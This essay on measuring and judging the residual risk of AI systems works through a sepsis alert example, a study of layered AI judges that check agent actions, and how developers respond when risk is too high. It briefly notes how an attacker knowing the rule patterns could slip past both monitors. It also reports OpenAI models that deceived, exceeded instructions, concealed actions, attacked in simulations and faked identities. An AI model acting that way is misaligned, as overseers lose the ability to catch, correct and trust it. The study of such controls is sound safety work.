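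Srivastava recommends running identical tests with the control on and off, which gives a better estimate. In an invented example, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 tests without the control and in 1 of 80 with it. Taken at face value, these results show the control cutting the rate of harm from 30% to 1.25%, making it 96% effective. With so few tests, though, both rates are uncertain. Srivastava compares the highest plausible rate with the control on to the lowest plausible rate with it off, and finds that as much as 41% of the risk may remain. A cautious developer would therefore claim 59% effectiveness. More tests would narrow the gap between 59% and 96%.

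This comparison suits software, where a tester can switch a control off in a safe copy of the system. The hospital can't withhold rounds from patients to see who deteriorates. It could compare wards that start the rounds in different months, although those wards may differ in other ways.

### Separate routes to harm

The sepsis estimate so far covers only patients harmed because the program missed them. R-BED keeps three routes to harm separate, each with its own calculation. For harm that follows from a failure, the calculation is:

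expected harm = P(failure) × P(harm given failure, with controls in place) × average severity

For the sepsis program, the probability of failure is 20 in 10,000. The probability that a failure does serious harm is 1 in 20, since the nurses miss a quarter of those 20 patients and a fifth of the ones they miss come to serious harm. The product is the same 1 in 10,000 as before, but the split lets the developer see that retraining lowers the first probability and the rounds lower the second.

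Srivastava further splits a control like the rounds, which must detect a problem and then respond to it, into noticing the failure, acting in time, and containing it. If staff notice 90% of failures, act in time on 80% of those, and contain 80% of the ones they act on in time, they stop only about 58% of all failures. A hospital that measured only how many patients its nurses recognised would overestimate what the rounds achieve.

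A system can also cause harm when it works exactly as intended. Suppose the program correctly identifies sepsis, a doctor prescribes the recommended antibiotic, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. Nothing failed, so testing for missed alerts would not find this risk. The hospital needs data on what happens to patients after correct alerts.

The remaining route is misuse. Its expected harm is the probability that somebody tries, times the probability that they succeed despite the controls, times the severity. The probability that somebody tries is hard to estimate because people respond to the system and its controls. If people learn that an agent approves almost any refund, more of them will ask for refunds, and last year's attempts will be a poor guide to next year's.

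### An upper bound or "not estimated"

R-BED requires each residual risk to be recorded as an upper bound or as explicitly unestimated, never as zero by default. A claim about a rate is unresolved unless the upper bound is at or below a threshold fixed before the test.

Suppose the sepsis program's figures come from one year's count, in which both the program and the nurses missed five of 200 patients with sepsis. That is 2.5%, but with numbers this small, another year's count could easily have been two or eight. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 5.2%. If the true rate were higher than that, a count of five or fewer would occur less than one time in 20. A rate of 5.2% means a little over 10 missed patients in 200, or about 2.1 serious harms per 10,000 admissions. That is just over the hospital's limit of two, although the best estimate is half the limit.

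If the hospital counted 400 patients and found the same miss rate, the upper bound would fall to about 1.7 serious harms, which is within the limit. That would take another year, and if the hospital held the program back until then, it would miss some patients whom the program would have caught. The new bound would still not account for the margin of error in the one-in-five chance of serious harm.

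Under the rule about missing evidence, the record marks a risk that has no data as not estimated. Srivastava's main example is an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. Tests can put an upper bound on how often the agent completes a refund over its limit. But there are no data on whether the refund policy itself harms customers when the agent applies it correctly, so the record gives no estimate for that risk.

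A blank cell in a table of risk estimates is easy to mistake for a small risk, and most spreadsheets count it as zero when they add up a column. If one of three risks is unknown, the sum of the other two is only a minimum for the total, so nobody can yet compare the overall residual risk with an upper limit.

An average can also hide a terrible worst case. For each hazard with severe or irreversible consequences, R-BED calls for at least one stress scenario, which is a bad but plausible combination of events with no probability assigned. For the sepsis program, this might be a failed laboratory feed on a night when half the nurses are off sick.

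Most of R-BED's parts are standard practice in other fields, as Srivastava acknowledges, but nobody has yet tested whether using them together leads to better decisions. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses to test, including whether the burden of keeping such records is acceptable to teams. Until then, the case for the method rests on argument. The argument is strong for upper bounds and explicit gaps, because without them a developer that runs fewer tests can end up with a lower estimate of risk.

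### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose the sepsis developer reconsiders the second, separately trained model, which would cost €300,000 a year. Like the first model, it misses 10% of sepsis cases. If its errors were independent of those made by the first model and the nurses, it would catch 90% of the five patients who still go unnoticed, or 4.5 a year. That would prevent 0.9 serious harms a year, at about €330,000 each. The earlier estimate of €1.5 million per harm prevented was based on the second model finding only one of the five. Whether the model is worth buying therefore depends on how many of the patients missed by the existing controls it would also miss.

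The quantity to estimate is the joint miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that every control in a set fails to stop. For two controls, A and B, it is:

joint miss rate = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

This is always true. The common mistake is to replace the last term with B's miss rate across all cases. The two rates are equal only if A's misses are no harder for B than other cases. The nurses' 75% was safe to use because it came from the 20 patients the program had missed, but it would not have been safe to use a figure for how well nurses recognise sepsis in general.

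Two controls can miss the same cases even if their developers shared no code or data, because some cases are hard for both. This alone can make multiplying their miss rates greatly underestimate how often both fail. Suppose two programs check 200 patients with sepsis, of whom 160 have the usual signs and 40 have few or none. Each program misses 5% of the usual cases and 80% of the unusual ones, for a total of 40 patients, or 20%. Multiplying 20% by 20% predicts that both programs will miss the same eight patients. But even if their errors are independent within each group, both will miss about 26 patients, nearly all of them unusual cases.

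Without evidence about how much two controls' misses overlap, their joint miss rate can only safely be given as a range. R-BED uses a result by Maurice Fréchet, under which the joint rate can be as high as the lower of the two individual miss rates. Two controls that each miss 10% of cases may together miss anywhere from 0% to 10%. At 10%, the second control catches nothing that the first misses, so it isn't counted as reducing risk until somebody tests both on the same cases.

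### A test on 560 dangerous actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran such a test on controls for AI agents. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database in a single step, so companies often check each action before it runs. One of the controls was a rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns that flags suspicious commands without an AI model. The others were AI judges, general-purpose language models that read the proposed action and return a verdict. Yang tested them on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous.

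| | Rule layer and one AI judge | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of each alone | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate predicted by multiplying | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.1% (about 6 actions) |
| Joint miss rate observed | 1.3% (7 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Equivalent layers | 2.06 | 1.32 |

Multiplying miss rates gives a good estimate of how often the rule layer and one judge both miss a dangerous action. It underestimates by a factor of nearly five how often the two judges both miss one, because they tend to miss the same actions. Each judge missed 59 dangerous actions. The rule layer missed seven of one judge's 59, or 12%, which is close to its usual rate. The other judge missed 29 of them, or 49%, compared with its overall miss rate of 10.5%.

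Yang turns these results into a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of fully independent controls, each about as accurate as those in the set, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product. For the rule layer and the judge, the geometric mean of 13.4% and 10.5% is 11.9%, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 1.25%. The result is ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) = −4.38 ÷ −2.13, or about 2.1. It is slightly above two because one fewer action got past both the rule layer and the judge than multiplication predicted, which could easily be chance. For the two judges, the geometric mean is 10.5%, and the result is ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.105) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25, or about 1.3, so two judges give roughly the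 protection of one and a third.

The measure is hard to interpret when one control is much weaker than the other. Two equally accurate controls with exactly the same blind spots score 1, but this minimum rises as their accuracy diverges. In one part of Yang's data, where the rule layer missed about half the dangerous actions, pairs that included it would have scored between 1.54 and 1.73 even with complete overlap. A score of 1.75 there is much weaker evidence that the controls have different blind spots than it would be for equally accurate controls, so Yang reports the minimum next to every score.

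The pattern held for the other pairs. On a stricter count of misses, every pair of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, while the rule layer with any one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together scored 1.65. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Pairing a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the others gave scores of 1.26 to 1.34. It isn't clear how much of the judges' overlap comes from hard cases. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses.

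A control's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it would add to the others. For each possible set of three judges, Yang looked at the dangerous actions that all three had failed to stop. On the stricter count, the rule layer caught 17 to 28 of these, depending on the set, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Adding a package of rules for cloud services then cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the larger rule layer caught no more of the actions that the judges had missed, because in every set at least one judge already stopped each action that the new rules caught.

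This doesn't show that companies should add a rule layer of text patterns to every AI judge. Yang also developed the rule layer, and its developers had tuned or patched it using the collections that supplied 473 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 53% of the other 87. Even if its errors were fully independent of the judge's, a control with that miss rate would let through about half of what the judge misses. On a separate set of risky commands from another research team, where every control missed most cases, the rule layer's scores were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

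Yang found no link between the rule layer's misses and the judges' but does not claim they are independent, because the data are too thin to rule out a moderate link. The tests also did not include an adversary who adapted to the controls. An attacker who knew the 174 patterns could write a command that matched none of them and then focus on fooling the judge. The score of 2.1 is based on a fixed set of actions, so it provides little evidence of how well the controls protect against such an attacker.

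The scores also apply only to particular versions of the judges. Yang logged which model answered each request and found that, for one judge, a version other than the one requested had answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the change could be detected only from the log. Another judge missed 95 dangerous actions in one round of tests, while an earlier version of it missed 21 in another round under somewhat different conditions. The overlap between pairs of judges stayed about the same, but an estimate of residual risk that used the wrong version's miss rate could be off by a factor of four.

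### Does sending a case to a human count as a catch?

The judges could block an action, allow it, allow it with a warning, or send it to a human for review. Yang's tests included no human reviewer, so referrals could be counted in two ways. The results for the two pairs in the table count a referral as a catch, while the stricter count treats it as a miss because the control itself did not stop the action.

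One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other. Changing the count altered five conclusions, and counting referrals as catches favoured that judge every time:

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a rule-and-judge pair did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
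| Dangerous actions it added to what the other three judges caught | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

This judge was the most accurate on the generous count, and its misses overlapped least with the others', but it was ordinary in both respects on the strict count. Yang calls all five changes reversals, which slightly overstates the last one, where this judge's advantage over pairs from a single company roughly halved.

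The right count depends on how many of the referred actions the reviewer stops. If a reviewer stopped 80% of the actions this judge referred, the judge's miss rate would be about 3%, between the two extremes. A company should count referrals as misses until it has measured its reviewers, under the rule that an unverified control gets no credit. A company with no reviewers should always count them as misses, because otherwise a judge that referred every action would have a perfect score.

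### Seven safeguards around one model

In a different setting, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied dependence among seven safeguards meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests. They used 100 such requests and, unlike Yang, let the tests adapt to the safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which requests got past each safeguard and calculated the correlation between the results for each pair, where zero means no relationship and one means perfect agreement. Excluding the strongest safeguard, which stopped nearly everything, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same tests with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that baseline. The correlations between safeguards therefore don't by themselves show a serious overlap.

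The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, largely because some requests were hard for any of them to stop. Request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards. On a second model that refused harmful requests more readily, it accounted for only 34%, so a developer can't apply one system's figure to another. Anyone measuring overlap between controls should include a run with no controls, because the pattern may already be there and they could wrongly attribute it to the controls.

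The study also gives some idea of how wrong a calculated joint miss rate can be. Six of the safeguards, tested one at a time, each let through between 65% and 75% of the requests. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that about 14% of requests would get past all six. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a better estimate, 47%, which was the share of requests that had got past all six in separate tests. When they tested the six together, 57% got through.

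Most of the gap between 14% and 57% disappears once the estimate allows for the same requests defeating several safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining 10 percentage points to safeguards changing one another's effect, which is a separate problem from shared blind spots. They tested two small open models from 2023, so the percentages may be quite different for current systems. But no calculation from separate tests would have revealed those 10 points, which is a good reason to test the complete set of controls before relying on an estimate of what gets past it.

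### When the tests find no failures

Some risk may remain even when a set of controls gets through a test without a single failure. If incidents fall from five a year to none, the before-and-after formula gives an effectiveness of 100%, which implies a residual risk of zero. But a control that lets through an average of three incidents a year will still have a year with none about one time in 20.

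If a test of n cases finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3 divided by n. Srivastava gives the number of clean tests needed for three common targets:

| To show that the failure rate is below | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row is easy to check. If a control failed 10% of the time, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%. Showing that the failure rate is 10 times lower takes about 10 times as many tests, which becomes expensive if a doctor has to examine every result.

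In the refund example, the first round of tests included 25 attempts to force the agent to complete a refund above its limit, and none succeeded. The upper bound was still 13.7%, above the 10% threshold. This bound is higher than the formula gives because Srivastava uses a slightly more cautious interval. The developer then added a check on the company's server, outside the model's control. An independent reviewer made 60 attempts, again without success, and the upper bound fell to 6%. That meets the threshold for a small pilot, but it would be a poor basis for letting the agent handle a million refunds.

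Yang met the same limit in one of the three collections of actions, which contained 129 dangerous actions. The rule layer together with any one judge caught them all, but by the formula, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Yang could calculate only a minimum for the number of equivalent layers, between 1.39 and 1.56 depending on the judge, so Yang could not determine whether the controls failed independently.

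Waiting to see whether harms occur is an impractical way to check a limit on rare ones. To confirm the limit of two serious harms per 10,000 admissions this way, the hospital would need about 15,000 admissions, or a year and a half, without a serious harm from a missed case. If the true rate is one a year, as expected, the chance of going that long without one is only about 22%, so a program well within the limit would probably fail this test.

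The hospital can get an answer sooner by counting missed patients, who are five times as common as seriously harmed ones. The limit allows a joint miss rate of 5%, and the hospital can show that the rate is no higher if the program or the nurses catch all of 59 patients with sepsis. That takes three to four months. The chance of finding no misses is no better than the chance of finding no serious harm in the longer test, so it makes more sense to plan a larger test that allows a few misses, as long as the hospital decides how many beforehand.

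All these bounds assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. A developer who rewords 30 cases in 100 ways each has 3,000 tests, but learns little more than it would from 30 if the controls handle every version of a case alike. A test on daytime patients puts no bound on what the program and the nurses miss at night.

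## Judging the remaining risk and acting when it is too high

Anyone who has estimated the risks of an AI system has two judgements to make: whether the residual risk from each hazard is acceptable, and whether the overall residual risk is. Suppose the sepsis program's limit of two serious harms per 10,000 admissions applies to each hazard separately, and the developer's plan also sets an overall limit of four. With invented figures for every hazard except missed sepsis, the estimates might look like this:

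| Hazard | Serious harms per 10,000 admissions |
|---|---|
| The program misses a case of sepsis | 1.0 |
| A false alert leads to needless antibiotics | 0.8 |
| Alerts draw nurses away from other patients | 1.2 |
| The laboratory feed fails | 0.9 |
| An alert appears on the wrong patient's record | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.5 |

Each hazard is within its own limit, but the program as a whole exceeds the overall limit. The developer therefore has to reduce at least one of the risks, and can reasonably start with whichever reduction is cheapest.

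A program can also fail the overall judgement because one control serves two hazards, as the nurses' rounds do for missed cases and needless antibiotics. If the nurses prevent three-quarters of each harm, the two hazards together cause 1.8 serious harms per 10,000 admissions when the rounds take place and 7.2 when they don't. If the rounds lapse on one night in ten, the averages are 1.3 for missed sepsis and about 1.0 for needless antibiotics, so both hazards still pass. But on the nights without rounds, those two hazards alone put the program far over its overall limit. The plan has to specify whether that limit applies to the yearly average or to every night.

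Manufacturers of medical devices used to judge overall residual risk in two steps, according to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*. They compared the risk with their criteria and, if it did not meet them, could look for evidence that the device's benefits outweighed it. It was unclear which criteria to use, which individual risks to include, and whether benefits could already count in the first step. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 replaced this with a single evaluation, which weighs all the individual residual risks together against the benefits of the intended use. The criteria for overall risk can differ from those for individual risks, but the manufacturer has to include them and the evaluation method in its plan.

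### Adding risks together

The total in the table is a sum of expected harms. Such a sum is valid even when hazards share a cause, provided each estimate allows for the times when a shared control fails. A sum of probabilities also gives an upper bound on the chance that a patient suffers at least one of the harms:

P(at least one harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The true chance is lower than the sum if the harms tend to affect the same patients, and it can never be higher. But neither sum measures how the harms cluster, so the same 4.5 harms could be isolated cases spread over a year or could all happen in one night.

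Scores from a risk matrix can't be added, because they are only ranks. Two risks that each score 2 on the NHS scale do not combine into a score of 4. A team could use the highest score instead, but a program with 40 risks scoring 2 would then get the same result as a program with one such risk.

Engineers in older industries often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. If they know how often each valve and sensor fails, they can calculate how often to expect the accident. A trained model has no comparable parts. A medical model's errors, for example, depend on which patients come in, and retraining can change many errors at once, so failure rates from last year's version may be wrong for this year's.

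Uncertainty is also hard to add up. If the upper bound on each risk in the table is twice the estimate, the upper bounds sum to nine harms per 10,000 admissions. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, nine is too pessimistic, because the estimates are unlikely all to be too low at once. The margins between the estimates and their upper bounds then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the upper bound on the total is about 6.6. But if all five estimates come from the same 200 patients, an unrepresentative sample could make them all too low together, and nine may be about right. For AI systems, the pessimistic figure is often safer because developers tend to reuse test data.

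Any total also leaves out hazards that nobody has listed or estimated, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that its list of hazards is unlikely to be complete. Interference with rights needs a separate total because it can't be measured on the same scale as injuries.

BSI also mentions comparing the device with similar ones on the market and asking a team of experts from several disciplines. Both methods help with a sepsis program, but if no similar device exists, the comparison is impossible and the experts have little evidence to work from.

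The hospital could instead count every serious harm on its wards, including those from hazards nobody had thought of. But patients come to harm for many other reasons. If 100 in 10,000 would be seriously harmed anyway, the yearly count varies by about ten through chance, which easily hides an extra 4.5. Even ignoring the harms the program prevents, a study would need roughly 400,000 admissions with the program, and as many without it, to have an even chance of distinguishing the extra harms from chance. A hazard-by-hazard total is therefore hard to replace, though it is less certain than its decimal places make it appear.

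### Redesign or retrain

When a risk is above its limit, changing the system is the best response because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do something. ISO 14971 and the AI Act both put design first, then protective measures, then information and training. The other options are to restrict who is exposed to the risk, accept it, or keep the system off the market.

The Chinese company Moonshot released the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. To limit misuse, it had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

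The control looks strong if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test, but weaker if we compare the new model with its predecessor. Without the control, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor, and the control removed only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. A hacker choosing between the two models Moonshot released would still find the new one far more useful. If Moonshot had set a limit of 50% on the test score beforehand, the new model would have exceeded it with or without the control.

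Like any measure of capability, the score can't show whether the residual risk is acceptable. The publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, probably matters more. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot published them on 4 November. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can now train the model further, including on the kind of material Moonshot left out, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

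Retraining is legitimate if the developer then tests the new version on cases it was not trained on and checks that earlier controls still work. The usual abuse is to keep retraining until the system passes the same test. If a developer adjusts the sepsis program after each failure and reruns it on the same 200 patients, the program will eventually pass, either because it has been fitted to those patients or by luck. Using new patients for the final test prevents this, but it costs money, and developers are most tempted to skip it when the release is already late.

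### Add a safeguard

If redesign can't bring the risk below its limit, the developer can add a safeguard, such as an alarm, an automatic block or a person who approves each decision. This is legitimate when somebody has shown that the safeguard works and acts before harm occurs. The developer abuses this option by using a safeguard to justify a release and then quietly dropping it.

A pilot in Utah shows how to withdraw a safeguard openly. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical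 treatments.

The biggest change comes at patient 101, when the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription and can only limit the damage from it. If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3%. After 500 correct prescriptions, it is 0.6%. Those error rates may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but they would be much too high for a drug with which one error in 200 could kill someone.

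The arithmetic also assumes that the physician finds no errors. If the physician had to correct six of the first 100 prescriptions, that would be a reason to continue the approvals past patient 100. A staged plan therefore needs a limit on errors at each stage as well as a number of patients. The weekly sample also needs a minimum size, because if the physician checks ten of every 200 prescriptions, any given error has a 5% chance of being found.

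### Warn and train users

Giving users information is the weakest way to reduce a risk, because it works only if they read it, remember it and have time to act on it. Relying on it is legitimate when design and safeguards can't remove the risk and the user can do something about it.

BSI treats information for safety, meaning instructions on what the user should do or avoid, as a risk control. It does not treat disclosure of residual risk as a control, because disclosure only describes the risk that remains so that the user can decide whether to use the device at all. For the sepsis program, "examine every patient every four hours, whatever the program shows" is information for safety, and "the program misses about one case in ten" is disclosure. Printing the second sentence therefore does not justify lowering the developer's risk estimate.

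Warnings also make it easy to relabel a hazard. Once the manual tells nurses to check every patient, the developer can record a missed case as "user error" instead of "program misses sepsis". The same number of patients are harmed, but someone else has to explain the harm. One defence is to name hazards after what happens to the patient, so that untreated sepsis is recorded under the same hazard whoever was at fault.

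### Narrow the permitted use

If the risk is too high for some uses but acceptable for others, the provider can restrict the system to the acceptable uses. BSI gives the example of excluding vulnerable groups of patients from a device's intended use.

An exclusion works only if staff can recognise the excluded cases beforehand. The hospital can keep the sepsis program off its children's ward, but it can't exclude patients whose sepsis shows few of the usual signs, because staff can't identify them until later. The program may do worst with these patients. An exclusion in the manual also does little if the provider expects people to ignore it. A technical restriction, such as blocking the program from opening the records of anyone under 18, is far better evidence that the use has narrowed.

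Exclusion can also hide a defect. In the earlier example, the program missed sepsis twice as often in minority patients as in majority patients. Restricting it to majority patients would improve its overall figures, but minority patients would lose its help and the provider would have less reason to fix the model. Such an exclusion needs a deadline for fixing the model and a check that the exclusion is lawful.

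### Weigh the risk against the benefits

Benefit-risk analysis is meant for cases where a risk stays above its limit after every practicable control, but the people who bear it would still be better off with the system than without it. For example, many cancer treatments have side effects that would exceed any ordinary limit, yet doctors rightly use them. ISO 14971 allows this analysis for individual risks and requires it for judging the overall residual risk.

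The overall judgement also stops a manufacturer from counting the same benefit several times. Suppose the sepsis program prevents three serious harms a year in a hospital with 10,000 admissions. That is more than the number of harms in any single row of the table, so five separate analyses could each conclude that the benefit outweighs the risk. Together, though, the five hazards cause 4.5 serious harms, more than the program prevents. Some of the missed cases would also have gone untreated without the program, but excluding that row still leaves 3.5 harms.

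Another common way to inflate a benefit is to compare the system with no care when the real alternative is decent care. The fair comparison for the Utah pilot is a doctor's appointment, including the wait and the price, not untreated acne. The comparison should also give most weight to benefits for the people at risk, rather than to saved bed-days.

The final AI Act doesn't define what makes a risk acceptable, so legal scholars disagree about whether it lets providers justify a risk by a system's usefulness. A provider of a high-risk system would be unwise to rely on benefits alone.

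### Refer the decision to someone with authority

A developer may also be left with a risk that is close to the limit or that it can't estimate. The decision whether to release the system then shouldn't fall to an engineer whose bonus depends on the release date. Referring it to someone more senior is legitimate if that person sees all the evidence and is free to refuse the release.

AI News reported in 2025 that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on new models and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. Under the assurance process in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, by contrast, a supplier can't approve its own release. Its hazard log and safety case have to pass review, along with other checks, before the Clinical Safety Group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release".

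The typical way to abuse risk acceptance is to keep asking until somebody agrees. If a clinical safety officer refuses to accept a risk and a commercial director then accepts it, the file may show only the director's signature. Keeping every refusal and its reasons on record makes this harder to hide.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jasper Jackson, a journalist who covers AI, argues that no AI company should have the final decision on its most capable models. He says companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market, and that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. Jackson supported the OpenAI decision he was writing about, so his argument is not just a complaint about a bad outcome. The main counterargument is that the developer knows its model best, and a regulator would depend on the developer's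 tests. That is a good reason to involve the developer but a weaker one for letting it decide alone. The FAA sets the limit for aircraft even though airlines and manufacturers know more about their aircraft than it does.

### Withhold or withdraw

If nothing else works, BSI is blunt that the manufacturer must abandon development. For a system already in use, the equivalent is withdrawal.

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kobie (2026) adds in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model did not tell people about some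 of the things it had or hadn't done.

Overstepping a task and concealing it are worse together than separately. A supervisor can often repair the damage from overstepping if the model reports what it did. If the model conceals it, the supervisor doesn't know there is anything to repair, so the risk from overstepping rises even if the model oversteps no more often.

Jain also described OpenAI's trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when the task becomes difficult. A model that stopped at every obstacle would rarely overstep, but it would also finish very little. This makes the problem hard to fix by retraining alone, though OpenAI is trying. Jackson reports that the company planned to build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. Reporters disagreed on whether this made the decision a cancellation or a delay. Associated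 Press called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

OpenAI deserves credit for withholding a model just before its annual developer event, but an outsider can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before the tests. The company may not have needed a fixed limit, because the new model was more deceptive than its predecessors and would have failed a simple comparison with them. But that comparison doesn't show whether a predecessor's own risk is acceptable. Jackson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had just published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, that model made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models,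 including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the rate in real use may differ, but withholding its successor did not reduce whatever risk it poses.

Withholding a model from customers also doesn't protect outsiders from its use inside the company. Kobie lists several incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems, including an Australian health statistics site. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the decision on GPT-6.1, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would move the judgement to a point where refusing to continue could still prevent the internal risk. OpenAI says it is working towards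 full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments common in aviation and nuclear power.

Companies can also misuse the decision to withhold a model. When a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release, some people will suspect that the announcement is advertising. Jackson expects OpenAI to face this accusation but doubts that it is true, partly because investors seem to react badly to safety concerns. Refusing to release a medical system can also be a way of avoiding blame, since patients harmed by its absence rarely know it exists.

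Withdrawing a system also carries risks. After two years with the sepsis program, nurses may be less practiced at spotting sepsis without it, so switching it off suddenly could leave patients worse off than before the hospital installed it. A withdrawal plan should cover extra staff and training for the weeks that follow. The plan has to be ready before release, because it is hard to write a good one during an emergency.

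### Making a risk look acceptable

Each of these responses at least leaves a decision that is easier to examine than a change in the limit or the list of hazards.

In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. According to AI News, OpenAI attached conditions, starting with a promise to confirm the situation rigorously. There is a reasonable argument for the clause, since one company's restraint may prevent little extra harm if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere. But the clause makes the strictest company's limit depend on the most careless company's behaviour, and two developers with such clauses could each lower their requirements by citing the other. A developer that uses such a clause should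 publish the old and new limits side by side.

Splitting a hazard is less conspicuous. If missed sepsis causes three serious harms per 10,000 admissions and the limit is two, the developer could replace that row with "missed sepsis, day shift" and "missed sepsis, night shift", at 1.5 each, and both would pass. This involves no false statement, and there may even be a good clinical reason for the split. The total would still be three, so the overall judgement can help catch the problem, as long as the overall limit hasn't moved as well. Fixing the list of hazards before testing, and giving reasons for any later split, would prevent most cases.

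### Who owns an accepted risk

An accepted risk needs an owner, a named person who answers for it and can act if it grows. A clinical safety officer who can see that the nurses' rounds are lapsing but has no budget for more nurses meets, at best, only the first of these conditions. The record should include the size of the risk, who bears it, why the owner accepted it and what change would reopen the decision.

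Ownership is hardest to settle when two organisations each run part of the protection. The sepsis developer's file lists 20 missed patients and names the nurses' rounds as the control. The hospital's file lists the rounds, which find 15 of those patients. Neither file shows that five patients still go unnoticed, which becomes clear only when someone combines the two. The hospital is the better owner of the risk to those five, since it runs the rounds and sees what happens to the patients. The developer should own the risk of the model missing the 20, because only the developer can retrain it.

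The hospital can't knowingly accept a risk that the developer hasn't disclosed. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to tell users about significant residual risks in the documents that come with a device. BSI's examples are side effects such as reddened skin after radiation therapy, which a doctor can weigh for each patient before choosing a treatment. A comparable disclosure for an AI system would give the miss rate for each group of patients, the version and conditions under which those rates were measured, and the risks that nobody has estimated. A general warning that "the program may not detect all cases" doesn't help the hospital plan, because it is true of every such program.

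### How the NHS passes risk from provider to deployer

England uses its paired standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, for this handover. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, compares them with the medical device standard from the deployer's side:

| | DCB0129 | DCB0160 | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Manufacturers of health IT | Organisations that deploy and use it | Manufacturers of medical devices |
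| Whose safety it covers | Patients | Patients | Patients, users and others |
| Clinical safety officer | Required | Required | Not required |
| What the deployer receives or produces | Receives the clinical safety case report | Produces its own local assessment | Receives a statement of residual risks |

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. Under ISO 14971, the risk file belongs to the manufacturer, which must disclose the residual risks but need not disclose its reasoning. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must give the deployer a report that covers the risks, the controls built into the system and the "transferred" controls, which the deployer must carry out. The deployer then assesses the system in its own setting under DCB0160. A hospital with both documents can check whether the developer's assumptions hold on its wards.

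The four-hourly rounds in the sepsis program are a transferred control. If the hospital's DCB0160 assessment shows that it can staff them only every eight hours, it should do more than file the report, because the developer's estimate of one serious harm per 10,000 admissions no longer applies. Without any credit for the rounds, the estimate is four per 10,000, twice the limit. The hospital can hire nurses, measure what eight-hourly rounds achieve, or refuse the program. If a hospital never agreed to a transferred control, or can't carry it out, patients bear the risk and nobody effectively owns it.

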